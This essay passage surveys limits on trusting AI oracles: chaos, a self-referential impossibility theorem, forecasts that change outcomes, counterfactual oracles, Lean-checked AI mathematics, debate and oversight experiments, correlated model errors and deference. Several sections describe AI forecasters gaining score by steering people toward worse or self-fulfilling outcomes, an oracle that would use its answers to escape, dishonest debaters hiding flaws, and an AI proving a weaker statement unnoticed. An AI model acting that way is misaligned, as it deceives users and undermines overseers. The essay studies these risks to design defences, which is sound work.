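Much about a chaotic system can still be predicted. Nobody can now say whether it will rain in Manchester on 7 March 2040, but people can estimate how often it rains there in March, and a superintelligence might do this better. Heninger and Johnson add that even such estimates are impossible for some systems, because their statistics also change unpredictably.

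The human brain may be partly chaotic. Single neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically in some conditions, but it is not yet known whether these effects spread through the whole brain. Carlsmith's example of manipulation involved an AI that can predict how a person will respond to anything it says. If some important aspects of human behaviour are unpredictable, as Heninger and Johnson think likely, people would be harder to manipulate.

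One reply is that an able system would choose plans that don't depend on such forecasts. People build roofs without being able to predict next year's weather. An expert pinball player can't predict the ball's path after several bounces, so they try to keep the ball where the flippers can control it. Someone could similarly ask an AI for a plan that works in any weather.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks chaos would make a superintelligence weak, but it is less help to someone who needs the forecast itself, such as an investor pricing a bet on whether a hurricane will hit Miami next September. The AI can still answer the investor truthfully by giving the long-run frequency of such hurricanes. That answer may be perfectly calibrated, though less informative than the investor hoped.

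### A program that no accurate system can judge

Suppose a woman never says anything false, and someone asks her, "Will you answer no to this question?" If she says yes, her answer is false, because she hasn't answered no. Saying no would also be false, because she would then have answered no, so she has to stay silent. A friend who trusts her never to say anything false can work this out and correctly say that she won't answer no.

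Panigrahy and Sharan (2026), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, prove a theorem about AI systems that has a similar structure. It uses three definitions:

- A system is *accurate* if it is never wrong when it answers. It may reply "don't know".
- A group of people *trust* a system if they all assume that it is accurate.
- A system is *human-level* at a task if, whenever a person has a provably correct solution to some instance of the task, the system has at least some chance of solving that instance.

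The theorem is that no system can be accurate, trusted and human-level all at once. People who use an AI as an oracle trust it in the theorem's sense, so the theorem applies to any accurate oracle.

The main example is the task of judging whether a program always stops or can run forever. Call the judging system A. In the simple version of the proof, A always finishes and always gives the same answer to the same question. Somebody then writes a program, G, which works as follows:

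1. Run A on the text of G, to judge whether G always stops.
2. If A answers "always stops", repeat a pointless step forever.
3. If A gives any other answer, stop.

Programmers have standard ways to give a program access to its own text. If A answers that G always stops, G runs forever and A is wrong. If A answers that G doesn't always stop, G stops and A is wrong again. An accurate A must therefore answer "don't know", which makes G stop. Anyone who assumes A is accurate can follow this reasoning and conclude that G always stops.

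The full proof also covers systems that sometimes run forever or answer at random. G can't run such a system and wait for it to finish, so it takes two inputs, a program P and a *trace*, a step-by-step record of A judging P. G stops if the trace is not a possible record of A at work, or if it ends in any verdict except "always stops". If the trace is possible and the verdict is "always stops", G runs P on the same two inputs and puts the word "Not" in front of whatever P produces.

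The first of the proof's two lemmas is that G always stops if A is accurate. G can check a finished trace in finite time, so the only step that might never finish is running P. But G runs P only if A has judged that P always stops, and if A is accurate, that judgment is correct.

The second lemma is that A never judges that G always stops. If it did, there would be a trace of A reaching that judgment, and somebody could give G its own text and this trace as inputs. G would run itself on the same inputs and put "Not" in front of the result. Its output would then have to equal that same output with "Not" in front, which is impossible.

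Panigrahy and Sharan state the second lemma for any A, but it seems to need an accurate one. A system that answered "always stops" for every program would give the same answer for G, and G would then call itself forever without producing any output. The theorem is about accurate systems, so this problem doesn't affect it.

The result doesn't depend on programs that run forever, because it also holds with a time limit. For a limit of a trillion steps, for example, Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program that doesn't stop within the limit if A is accurate, but A has to answer "don't know" unless A itself runs for nearly a trillion steps. They prove similar results for planning, finding a route through a network, and judging whether a program will do something harmful.

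Accuracy is a demanding requirement, so they also consider a system, A, that is only calibrated. If A answers "halts" in some share of its runs, the program's real chance of halting must be within 25 percentage points of that share. Their program runs A on the program's own text many times to test whether A answers "halts" more than half the time. If so, the program runs forever, and if not, it stops. The test is right at least 99 per cent of the time when the share is clearly above or below half. So the program almost never halts if A answers "halts" in 70 per cent of runs, and almost always halts if A does so in 30 per cent. Both results break the 25-point limit. A calibrated A can never answer "halts", and the program then halts at least 99 per cent of the time. This version assumes that A always finishes.

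Under these strict definitions, one unsolved instance is enough to stop a system from being human-level, and the instance here is built from the system itself. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that the system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They also consider training a new version of A to recognise G. This would work for G, but somebody could use the new version to build another program with the same property.

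The people in the theorem have only a slight advantage over A. Their proof that G always stops assumes that A is accurate, so it fails if A is not. Without that assumption, they can show only that G always stops if A is accurate, a statement A could also output.

For this reason the theorem doesn't support an argument by the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose. They argued that people can see the truth of certain mathematical statements that a given formal system can't prove, and so have insights no machine can have. A standard objection is that people can't be certain their own reasoning is sound. Panigrahy and Sharan say their aim is different and that they don't claim people reason better than AI in general.

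The theorem rules out an accurate oracle that can answer everything its users can prove, but an oracle could still be right whenever it answers. Training a system well in when to abstain would bring it closer to that. The theorem doesn't explain any of the mistakes that current systems make about coffee mugs or the letters in a word.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Forecasts of tomorrow's weather don't affect the weather, but a forecast that a bank will fail may cause it to fail. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to take their money out. If the newspaper publishes a probability *p*, the real probability of a run becomes:

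*p* − 1.5 × (*p* − 0.1) × (*p* − 0.6) × (*p* − 0.9)

If the newspaper publishes 30 per cent, the real chance falls to 24.6 per cent, so the forecast is wrong. But if it publishes 10, 60 or 90 per cent, one of the brackets is zero and the forecast matches the real chance. Oesterheld and colleagues call such a forecast a *fixed point*. The AI could honestly give any of the three, and all would pass the consistency checks used to find contradictory football forecasts. However much the AI knows about the bank, it can't choose between them on accuracy alone, and the choice may decide whether the bank survives.

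There may also be no accurate forecast to publish. Suppose the central bank will rescue the bank only if the published chance of a run is 50 per cent or more. The actual chance is 5 per cent with a rescue and 80 per cent without one. Any published figure below 50 per cent would therefore be too low, and any other figure would be too high. Even an AI that knew all this would have no correct figure to publish, though it could privately tell the central bank what would happen in each case.

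This example works because the central bank's response jumps at 50 per cent. If the response changes smoothly with the forecast, there is at least one fixed point. Suppose the chance of a run falls steadily from 80 to 5 per cent as the published figure rises from 40 to 60. A published forecast of about 48 per cent would then match the actual chance of a run.

### Why good scores don't guarantee honest forecasts

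Forecasters are usually scored with a *proper scoring rule*, which gives the best average score to someone who reports their real belief. The logarithmic penalty used in pretraining is one such rule. Another is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

These rules can reward a dishonest forecast when the forecast affects the outcome. Under the squared penalty, the bank forecasts do as follows:

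| Published chance of a run | Real chance that results | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

An AI optimised only for its score would publish a forecast that the bank has a 100 per cent chance of failing. The forecast would not be honest, since the real chance would be 94.6 per cent, and publishing it would very probably ruin the bank. It would score well because it would make the outcome easier to predict.

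Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast almost never matches the real probability, except at extremes such as 0 or 100 per cent. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10 per cent were common.

When there are only two possible outcomes and a known limit on the forecast's influence, an oracle's designers can choose a scoring rule that makes the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as they like. But the stakes under such a rule vary enormously. A newspaper might have to pay a human forecaster millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can remove the error completely.

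Another approach is to train the AI to match whatever happened after its last forecast, without rewarding it for the forecast's effect. In the bank example, an AI that started at 59 per cent would drift down to 10 per cent, and one that started at 61 would drift up to 90. Both would end with an honest forecast. This is better than an AI that seeks out the most predictable result, but the bank could still fail because of where the AI happened to start.

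### An answer for a world where nobody reads it

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) tries to remove an Oracle AI's incentive to influence people. The paper assumes the worst case, an Oracle that is arbitrarily intelligent and would use its answers to escape if it gained by doing so. The proposed *counterfactual Oracle* earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer.

Each question has a small chance of triggering an *erasure event*, in which an automatic system hides the answer from everyone. The system then waits for the real outcome and rewards the Oracle according to how close its answer was. If there is no erasure, the Oracle gets no reward, and people see the answer only after the Oracle has shut down. The Oracle can't gain anything from their reaction, so its best strategy is to predict what will happen if nobody reads its prediction.

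An oracle may correctly predict what will happen if nobody sees its prediction, but people may want to know what will happen once they do see it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When nobody saw a prediction, each company made a fixed profit. When people did see it, the profit was 70 per cent of that amount plus 60 per cent of the prediction. For a company that would have made 6, the network learned to predict 6. When people saw that prediction, the company made 4.2 + 3.6, or 7.8. During training, the error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for published ones.

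A published prediction of 10.5 would have been right for this company, because 70 per cent of 6 plus 60 per cent of 10.5 is 10.5. An investor would have preferred that figure, but sometimes people prefer the counterfactual answer. If an Oracle predicts that a dam will burst, people can repair it and be glad that the prediction didn't come true. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes this point about warnings, and proposes a variant in which erasures occur only in the world model that the AI uses for planning.

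The original design limits what people can ask, because the automatic system has to be able to score the answer. Asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if people would test the treatment after the answer was erased. People also must not ask a second Oracle the same question after an erasure. If the first Oracle predicted that they would, its answer would describe a world in which people had read the second Oracle's answer. The design also does not reduce honest errors.

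### Two forecasters in competition

People often want a forecast so they can choose what to do. They could ask an AI what would happen under each option, then take the best one. Each forecast already assumes that people take a particular option, so taking that option can't make the forecast false. But the AI can still influence which option people choose.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) explains this with an example from Othman and Sandholm. Option 1 has a 50 per cent chance of a good result and option 2 has a 25 per cent chance. The forecaster's score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever happened, so scores closer to zero are better. If the forecaster is honest, people choose option 1 and its average score is −0.69. If it claims that option 1 has only a 20 per cent chance but is honest about option 2, people choose option 2 and its average score is −0.56.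 The forecaster gains by steering people to the worse option because the result there is easier to predict.

Hudson proposes using at least two forecasters and scoring each by how much better it does than the others. In one version, people judge each option by the most hopeful forecast they receive for it. Suppose the first forecaster again claims 20 per cent for option 1 and the second honestly says 50. People choose option 1, and the first forecaster's average score is 0.22 below the second's. If both claim 20 per cent, people choose option 2 and the forecasters tie, but either could gain 0.22 by being honest. Steering people to a more predictable option helps both forecasters equally, so it no longer gives either one an advantage.

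Hudson proves that with this arrangement people choose the option they really prefer, provided that the forecasters know the true probabilities. In toy-environment experiments, training on the competitive score made forecasts more accurate and could remove manipulation that a model had already learned. The condition about true probabilities matters for anyone hoping to use such a system as an oracle, because two forecasters who share a mistaken belief will tie, and nobody could detect the error from their scores.

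### Whether mistakes disappear

None of these limits forces an AI to say anything false. It can give a probability for a chaotic event, decline to judge G, and state what would follow from each forecast about a bank. A sufficiently able system might therefore almost never make a mistake, though people disagree about how likely that is.

The optimistic argument is that a very intelligent system could build a simulation out of many identical parts and fit that to the data, rather than fit a pattern directly as FourCastNet did with storms. A simulated gas might have a million molecules but need only one mass and one law of force, so a few measurements would be enough to fit it. The simulation should then be right about conditions that nobody has observed, as long as the real world consists of the same sort of parts. The system could use a simulation of atoms to build one of molecules that needs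 less computation, and continue in this way through cells and people to whole societies. On this view, errors almost vanish above some level of ability.

The opposing view is that reliable knowledge of how to do something new comes mainly from trying it and failing. Books save people from repeating old failures, but only because someone failed first and the lesson was recorded. An AI that attempts something radically new will have no such record to learn from. Greater ability lets it attempt harder things that no one has tested, so it keeps making mistakes.

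Optimists reply that existing data contain much more than people have extracted from them, and may already be enough to work out how to do many things that nobody has done or even thought of doing. This is surely true to some extent. Without any new experiment, AI systems have solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. But mathematics is unusual, because a proof doesn't require anyone to measure anything about the world.

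The simulation argument is strongest where the laws are well known and each level can be modelled without the details of the one below. Heninger and Johnson give a reason to doubt that people can be modelled this way. If a neuron behaves chaotically, a simplified model of it may leave out details that affect what the brain does next. The modeller would then have to simulate the neuron's proteins, and perhaps their atoms too, which would take far more computation.

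The first condition can fail without warning. In 1850, Newton's laws agreed with nearly everything anyone had measured. A perfect reasoner who used them to predict how a clock would run on a modern navigation satellite would have been wrong by about 38 millionths of a second a day, enough to put positions on the ground off by kilometres. A cautious reasoner would have kept some doubt about such an unfamiliar case, but the measurements of 1850 gave little indication of the error's size or direction.

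Humans make such errors too. Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's last theorem had a serious gap, which he repaired the following year after other mathematicians checked the proof and found it. Some people play down such errors because they don't stop humans from being far more powerful than chimpanzees. They are right about power, since a system can recover from many mistakes and still achieve its goals, but a person relying on a single answer may have no chance to recover.

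## Getting correct answers from a source that is sometimes wrong

A person can safely rely on a fallible source if something catches its false answers before anyone acts on them. Mathematicians and computer scientists have found several ways to catch them. These methods work very well on some questions, but each depends on a feature that most questions lack.

### Answers that carry their own proof

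Suppose someone asks a machine for the factors of 8,051 and it answers 83 and 97. Multiplying these by hand takes a minute and gives 8,051, so the answer is right whoever gave it. For a number with many hundreds of digits, finding the factors may be beyond every existing computer, but a computer can still multiply them in a fraction of a second.

A check like this can make even a very poor source dependable. If a machine finds the right factors in only one attempt in 1,000, its user can discard every answer that fails the multiplication and keep asking until one passes. A low success rate makes this take longer but doesn't make the accepted answer less accurate.

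The method needs answers that come with easily checked evidence, and for many questions only a "yes" does. If a machine is asked whether a lorry can visit 50 towns in under 2,000 kilometres and answers "yes", it can give the route, and anyone can add up the distances. If it answers "no", nobody knows a kind of short proof that would work in every case.

### Lean and the 722 manuscripts

Lean can check a mathematical proof, much as multiplication can check a proposed factorization, because the fairly small program at its core rejects any proof with a faulty step.

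On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, produced by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27 per cent. About 42 per cent of the results come with a complete Lean proof. The rest are written only in ordinary mathematical prose, and OpenAI warned that some of them might contain errors.

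Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. Within 24 hours, OpenAI withdrew all three and revised 14 others. Accounts differ about who found the problem. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that its own audit found it, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

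These 17 manuscripts are about 2 per cent of the total, but that figure includes only faults found by then. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but also expects errors in some proofs, possibly serious ones. Infobae reports that he is concerned about the majority that have no Lean proof.

Human checking is slow by comparison. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), he thought seven were relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. On average, the model had used computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result.

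Results that rely on other new results are even harder to trust. One 62-page manuscript is about whether any algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions. Its proof uses two other new results from the same release, both of which Leech and colleagues described as unconfirmed. If each of the three manuscripts had an independent 90 per cent chance of being sound, the whole argument would have a 73 per cent chance.

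Other results have much firmer support. A 199-page paper rules out zeros of the Riemann zeta function in a wide region where nobody could exclude them before. The function's zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The result has a Lean proof, and somebody outside OpenAI has re-run the check.

### What a person still has to read

Lean can show that a proof establishes a formal statement, but it can't show that the statement is the one people wanted proved. Suppose an AI has to prove that there are infinitely many pairs of primes two apart, such as 11 and 13. It writes in Lean that for every number *n* there are primes *p* and *q*, both above *n*, that differ by at most 2. This looks right, but it doesn't require *p* and *q* to be different, so the AI can use the same large prime for both. Lean would accept the proof because the statement is true, even though it isn't the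 twin prime conjecture.

When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after OpenAI's release, nobody had yet confirmed that the release's formal statements matched the original problems. But reading statements is far less work than reading proofs. The statement about the zeta function is nine lines long and uses the standard definition from Lean's shared library, so there is little room for a trick. An earlier OpenAI release in August had ten results in 249 pages. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), each came with a formal proof that a machine can re-check. A reader therefore mainly has to check the formal statements.

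Five physicists did this kind of check for a later OpenAI result on Yang–Mills theory, the equations that physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they compared the Lean version, about a million lines long, with the problem it was meant to solve, and said on 10 November that they were satisfied. They said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof.

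People can also guard against faults in the checking itself. The blogger gasstationmanager (2026) recommends in *Updates* keeping the theorem statements in separate files and comparing every finished proof with them, so that an AI can't prove a different statement unnoticed. A bug in one checker matters less if other checkers also accept the proof. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* reports that Anthropic's Lean proof of a conjecture from 1979 passed three checkers that programmers had built independently.

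Even then, Lean confirms only the Lean proof, which may differ from the written one beside it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show this with a bad proof of a true theorem, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. Their proof factors the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which gives −1 at *x* = 0, where the true value is 1. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to write the argument in Lean, it found the right factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and produced a correct proof. Someone who knew only that Lean had accepted the translation might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

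Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. One bound in the paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, but the matching bound in Lean requires five, so Lean has not confirmed the paper's stronger claim. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The mismatch matters a lot to a mathematician who wants to reuse a step from the paper, but not to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true.

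### Correcting a program by asking it something else

In 1990 Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld described a way to get correct answers from a faulty program that supplies no proofs. Their *Self-Testing/Correcting with Applications to Numerical Problems* deals with functions whose values at different inputs are related in a known way.

The simplest case is a linear function, for which *f*(*x* + *y*) = *f*(*x*) + *f*(*y*). Let *f* multiply a two-digit number by 7 and keep only the last two digits of the result, with all sums and differences also cut to their last two digits. A program, P, computes *f* correctly for 99 of the 100 possible inputs, but for 12 it gives 50 instead of 84. Asking P about 12 three times would produce 50 each time.

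Suppose the user picks a random number *r* and computes P(12 + *r*) − P(*r*) instead. If *r* is 30, P gives 94 for 42 and 10 for 30, and the difference is 84. This fails only if one of the two calls uses the bad input, which happens when *r* is 0 or 12. So the method is right for 98 of the 100 choices of *r*.

The same reasoning covers every other input. Whatever *x* is, both *r* and *x* + *r* are equally likely to be any of the 100 numbers, so each call has a 1 per cent chance of hitting the fault. The chance that at least one call does is no more than 2 per cent. If the user makes three runs with fresh random numbers and takes the majority, the result is wrong only when at least two runs are wrong:

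3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.0012, or about 0.1%

This turns an average into a guarantee about every input. P's 99 per cent score did not guarantee a correct answer for 12, and an attacker who knew about the fault could have asked about 12 every time. Each run of the corrected version has at least a 98 per cent chance of being right, even on the input an attacker would choose. KataGo needs a defence of this kind.

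The user also needs to know that P is wrong only rarely. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld showed how to test this by checking whether P(*x* + *y*) = P(*x*) + P(*y*) for many random pairs. If the equation nearly always holds, P must agree with some linear function on most inputs. That function might multiply by 8 instead of 7, but the user could detect this from the corrected answer for the input 1.

The method works because the user can disguise a hard question as random ones, on which the program is usually right, and then work out the original answer from its replies. Most questions lack the structure this requires. For example, nobody knows how to add a random amount to the question of whether a bridge will stand and then subtract it from the answer. Ordinary changes to a question are a poor substitute because they can leave the source of the error in place. A user can rotate or reflect a Go board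 in eight ways, but if KataGo misjudges a ring of stones, all eight boards still contain the ring.

"Self-correction" can also mean a language model reviewing its own answer, which offers no comparable guarantee. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which such reviews often made a model's reasoning worse, and in which the apparent gains depended on outside feedback. The paper proposes that models write out the patterns of reasoning they use, so that people can inspect and endorse them for later users. This might save a lot of repeated checking, but only where someone can judge the pattern.

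### Questioning a stronger mind

A weak checker can do more if it can ask questions. Suppose a colour-blind man has two balls that look identical to him, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. The man holds one in each hand, puts them behind his back, and tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them. He then shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If the colours differ, his friend always knows. If the balls are the same, the friend can only guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million. So after 20 right answers, the man can be confident that the colours differ, even though he can't see the difference himself.

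Computer scientists call this an *interactive proof*. Building on work by Carsten Lund and others, Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that a checker with little computing power can use one to verify the answer to any problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computation took. Here "reasonable" means that the memory grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Such problems include working out who wins a game under perfect play, provided that the game has a modest limit on its number of moves.

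The checker doesn't have to trust the answerer, and greater intelligence doesn't help the answerer cheat. But the answerer must not be able to predict the checker's random choices, and somebody must first put the question in exact mathematical form. The second condition excludes most of what people want to know about medicine or politics.

### Two debaters and a judge

*Debate* is meant to extend this idea to questions in ordinary language. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. Suppose one debater claims that 1,024 invoices add up to £500,000, and the other disputes this. The challenger asks for the total of each half of the pile. If the £500,000 is wrong and the two subtotals add up to it, at least one of them must be wrong too. The challenger picks a wrong one,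 and the debaters split that half in the same way. After ten splits, only one invoice is left, and the judge reads it.

The judge has settled a dispute about 1,024 invoices by doing ten additions and reading one document. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with little computing power can decide the same wide class of problems that Shamir's result covers.

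The result assumes that the judge reads the last invoice correctly, that the question breaks into parts whose answers determine the whole, and that the challenger knows which half is wrong. If the debaters share a mistaken belief about an invoice, neither will dispute it, and the judge will never see that invoice.

A dishonest debater can hide a flaw in a long argument so well that an honest opponent may know the conclusion is false but be unable to find the bad step. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras, describes rules under which an honest debater can win without needing much more computing power than its opponent. The proof requires the argument to be stable, roughly meaning that small errors about its parts don't change the conclusion much. Some good arguments, such as proofs that a single wrong sign would ruin,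 are not stable.

Experiments with debate have given mixed results. Akbir Khan, John Hughes and colleagues (2024) had judges answer questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 per cent without one. But the judges lacked only the text, which the debaters could quote to them. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) used language models as judges on a wider range of tasks. Debate helped when the judge was missing information, but results were mixed when the judge could see everything and was only a weaker reasoner than the debaters. A person judging a superhuman AI would be closer to the second situation.

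In 2025 Salman Rahman and colleagues tested debate on claims about COVID-19, a subject on which many judges already had strong opinions. The judges were about 10 per cent more accurate after hearing two AI advisers argue than after hearing one. The gain was about 15 per cent for people with mainstream views but under 5 per cent for sceptics, whose starting beliefs were more likely to mislead them.

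In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues had language models play several oversight games to measure how an overseer's success rate changes as the gap in ability grows. They estimated that an overseer would succeed against a system rated 400 points higher in 52 per cent of debates, but in only 10 per cent of games about finding a deliberate flaw in a program. In chess, a player with a 400-point advantage would win about ten games in eleven. The games in the study have simple rules, so the estimates might not carry over to real supervision, but they suggest that a protocol can't make up for an arbitrarily weak overseer.

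### Agreement between models

The easiest method is to ask several models and accept the majority answer. A majority vote worked for the multiplication program because the random numbers made the errors in separate runs independent. Nothing makes the errors independent when three language models answer the same question.

Suppose three models each answer 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, the majority answer is wrong 2.8 per cent of the time. If instead half of each model's errors are shared, so that all three are wrong on the same 5 per cent of questions, and the rest are independent, the majority answer is wrong about 5.8 per cent of the time. Adding a hundred more models with the same shared errors would bring the error rate closer to 5 per cent but never below it.

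*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined how often real models make the same mistakes. Two good models will often agree because both are right, so the main measure is how often they picked the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. If models chose at random among three wrong options, they would match a third of the time. On one public set of test results, the models matched 60 per cent of the time.

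Models shared more errors when they came from the same developer, had the same underlying design, or were individually more accurate. Choosing the best models for a panel therefore also tends to select models that fail together. The paper acknowledges that part of the overlap may come from the tests, because some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others and accurate models may choose those more often. Even if so, a user who relies on the panel's vote still gets the shared wrong answer.

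Shared errors also make the common practice of using one model to grade another's answers less reliable, since the grader will tend to mark a wrong answer correct if it would have made the same mistake.

Developers can measure shared errors on questions with known answers and choose models that fail on different ones. A panel selected this way should do better than three copies of the same system, though the models might still share errors on questions the test didn't include. Disagreement is easier to interpret than agreement because it shows that at least one model is wrong. An engineer who can run only a few laboratory tests could test the designs the models disagree about. In the example above, that would catch many of the independent errors but none of the shared 5 per cent.

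## How far a person should defer to the machine

Most answers don't come with a Lean proof, and few people who consult an AI will stage a debate about what it tells them. They have to choose between the AI's answer and any opinion of their own. *Deference* means adopting the source's answer in place of one's own judgement. Philosophers developed two main positions on deference to doctors and other human experts before anyone applied them to AI.

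### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that a legitimate political authority's directive replaces the reasons people would otherwise have acted on. In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), Linda Zagzebski extended this idea, which philosophers call *preemption*, from action to belief. Suppose a patient thinks a rash is eczema and a dermatologist says it is scabies. On Zagzebski's view, a patient who recognises the dermatologist as an authority should believe it is scabies and stop counting their own reasons for thinking otherwise.

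Defenders of full deference appeal to the authority's track record. If a dermatologist is right about 95 rashes in 100 and the patient about 60, a patient who always believes the dermatologist will also be right about 95. A patient who sometimes overrules the dermatologist will do better only if they are right more often than the dermatologist in those cases, which seems unlikely. The dermatologist has also already looked at the rash, so a patient who weighs its appearance again counts the same evidence twice.

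On the rival *total evidence* view, the dermatologist's opinion is one piece of evidence, often a very strong one, and the patient should weigh it with everything else. The patient may know something the dermatologist doesn't, for example that they changed their washing powder last week. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey adds that preemption can trap people in a corrupt community. A cult member who has set aside every independent reason has no way left to notice that the leader is wrong.

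*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) argues that the objections to preemption become stronger when the authority is a machine. Users who know of an AI's excellent results may assume that it has already taken into account everything they know. Its answers may lack the hesitation that would warn them that a human expert was unsure. It may also give no reasons, so a doctor who accepts its diagnosis gives up their own reasons for the belief without gaining new ones. The last two points apply more to a program that labels X-rays than to a chatbot, which can explain its answers at whatever length the user wants.

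### Whether a machine can be an authority

Some philosophers think that an authority must have beliefs and be able to communicate its reasons, which would probably exclude today's AI. Rico Hauswald, in *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025), favours revising this standard view so that language models can qualify. Lange also thinks some AI systems can qualify, and judges a source by whether it is better placed to supply reliable knowledge.

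Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, replies that language models can't be epistemic authorities because they can't take responsibility or be held accountable. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, argues that opaque AI systems don't fit the account of trust in science that philosophers largely accept. Scientists constantly rely on colleagues' work that they can't check, and on this account that requires trust between people who are accountable for what they do. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) goes further and denies that an AI can have genuine expertise, however accurate its predictions.

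These objections matter more for deciding whom to blame than for deciding what to believe. People reasonably believe a thermometer's readings even though nobody holds it accountable. Similarly, in *Calibrated Epistemic Deference to Conversational AI in Mental Healthcare*, Lange accepts that it is inappropriate to trust a chatbot as one trusts a therapist, but argues that its outputs can still count as reasons, weighted in proportion to its demonstrated reliability.

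Accountability has some value as evidence. A surgeon who could lose her licence has a motive to be careful, which gives a patient some reason to believe her even without seeing her results. A user of a machine without that motive has to rely more on its track record.

Lange uses Christoph Jäger's definition, under which someone is an authority only for a particular person, in a particular domain, at a particular time. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is the source of a much broader rule. As stated in the wiki entry *Principle of epistemic deference*, the rule is that humanity should defer to a superintelligence whenever feasible, because its beliefs are more likely to be true than ours. This rule turns the argument from superiority into a policy and lacks the same premise.

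### When the person and the machine disagree

Suppose a person and a machine answer yes-or-no questions, and their errors are independent. The person is right 80 per cent of the time on every kind of question. The machine is right 99 per cent of the time on familiar questions but only 60 per cent on unfamiliar ones.

In 1,000 familiar questions, the person gets 200 wrong, and the machine is right about 99 per cent of those, or 198. The person gets the other 800 right, and the machine is wrong about 1 per cent of those, or 8. They therefore disagree 206 times, and the machine is right in 198 of the disagreements. The same steps give the figures for unfamiliar questions:

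| Per 1,000 questions | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | 206 | 440 |
| Machine right | 198 | 120 |
| Person right | 8 | 320 |
| Machine's share | 96% | 27% |

Someone who disagrees with the machine should nearly always give way on a familiar question, and should usually stand firm on an unfamiliar one.

On familiar questions, preemption and the total evidence view lead to the same answer but with different confidence. A strict believer in preemption stays 99 per cent sure of the machine's answer whatever their own opinion was. Someone who weighs all the evidence is 96 per cent sure after a disagreement and 99.7 per cent sure after an agreement. The two views lead to different answers when the person has unusually good evidence. Suppose the person has just measured something by a method that errs one time in 1,000. If the machine disagrees with the result, the person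 is right about 91 per cent of the time, even though the machine is right 99 per cent of the time overall.

The harder problem is that users often can't tell familiar questions from unfamiliar ones. If one question in ten is unfamiliar, someone who always follows the machine is right 95.1 per cent of the time. This would rise to 97.1 per cent if the person answered all the unfamiliar questions and left the rest to the machine. Overruling the machine raises the chance of a right answer by 20 percentage points if the question is unfamiliar, but lowers it by 19 if the question is familiar. It therefore helps overall only if at least about 49 per cent of the questions the person answers are unfamiliar. A vague feeling that a question is odd probably won't meet that standard when nine questions in ten are familiar.

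A disagreement is a small clue that the question is unfamiliar. With the same mix, about 19 per cent of disagreements are about unfamiliar questions, nearly twice their share of all questions. But the machine is still right in 83 per cent of all disagreements, so a person with no other clue should follow it. A well-calibrated machine would help by reporting 60 per cent confidence on the unfamiliar questions, though calibration often gets worse on such questions.

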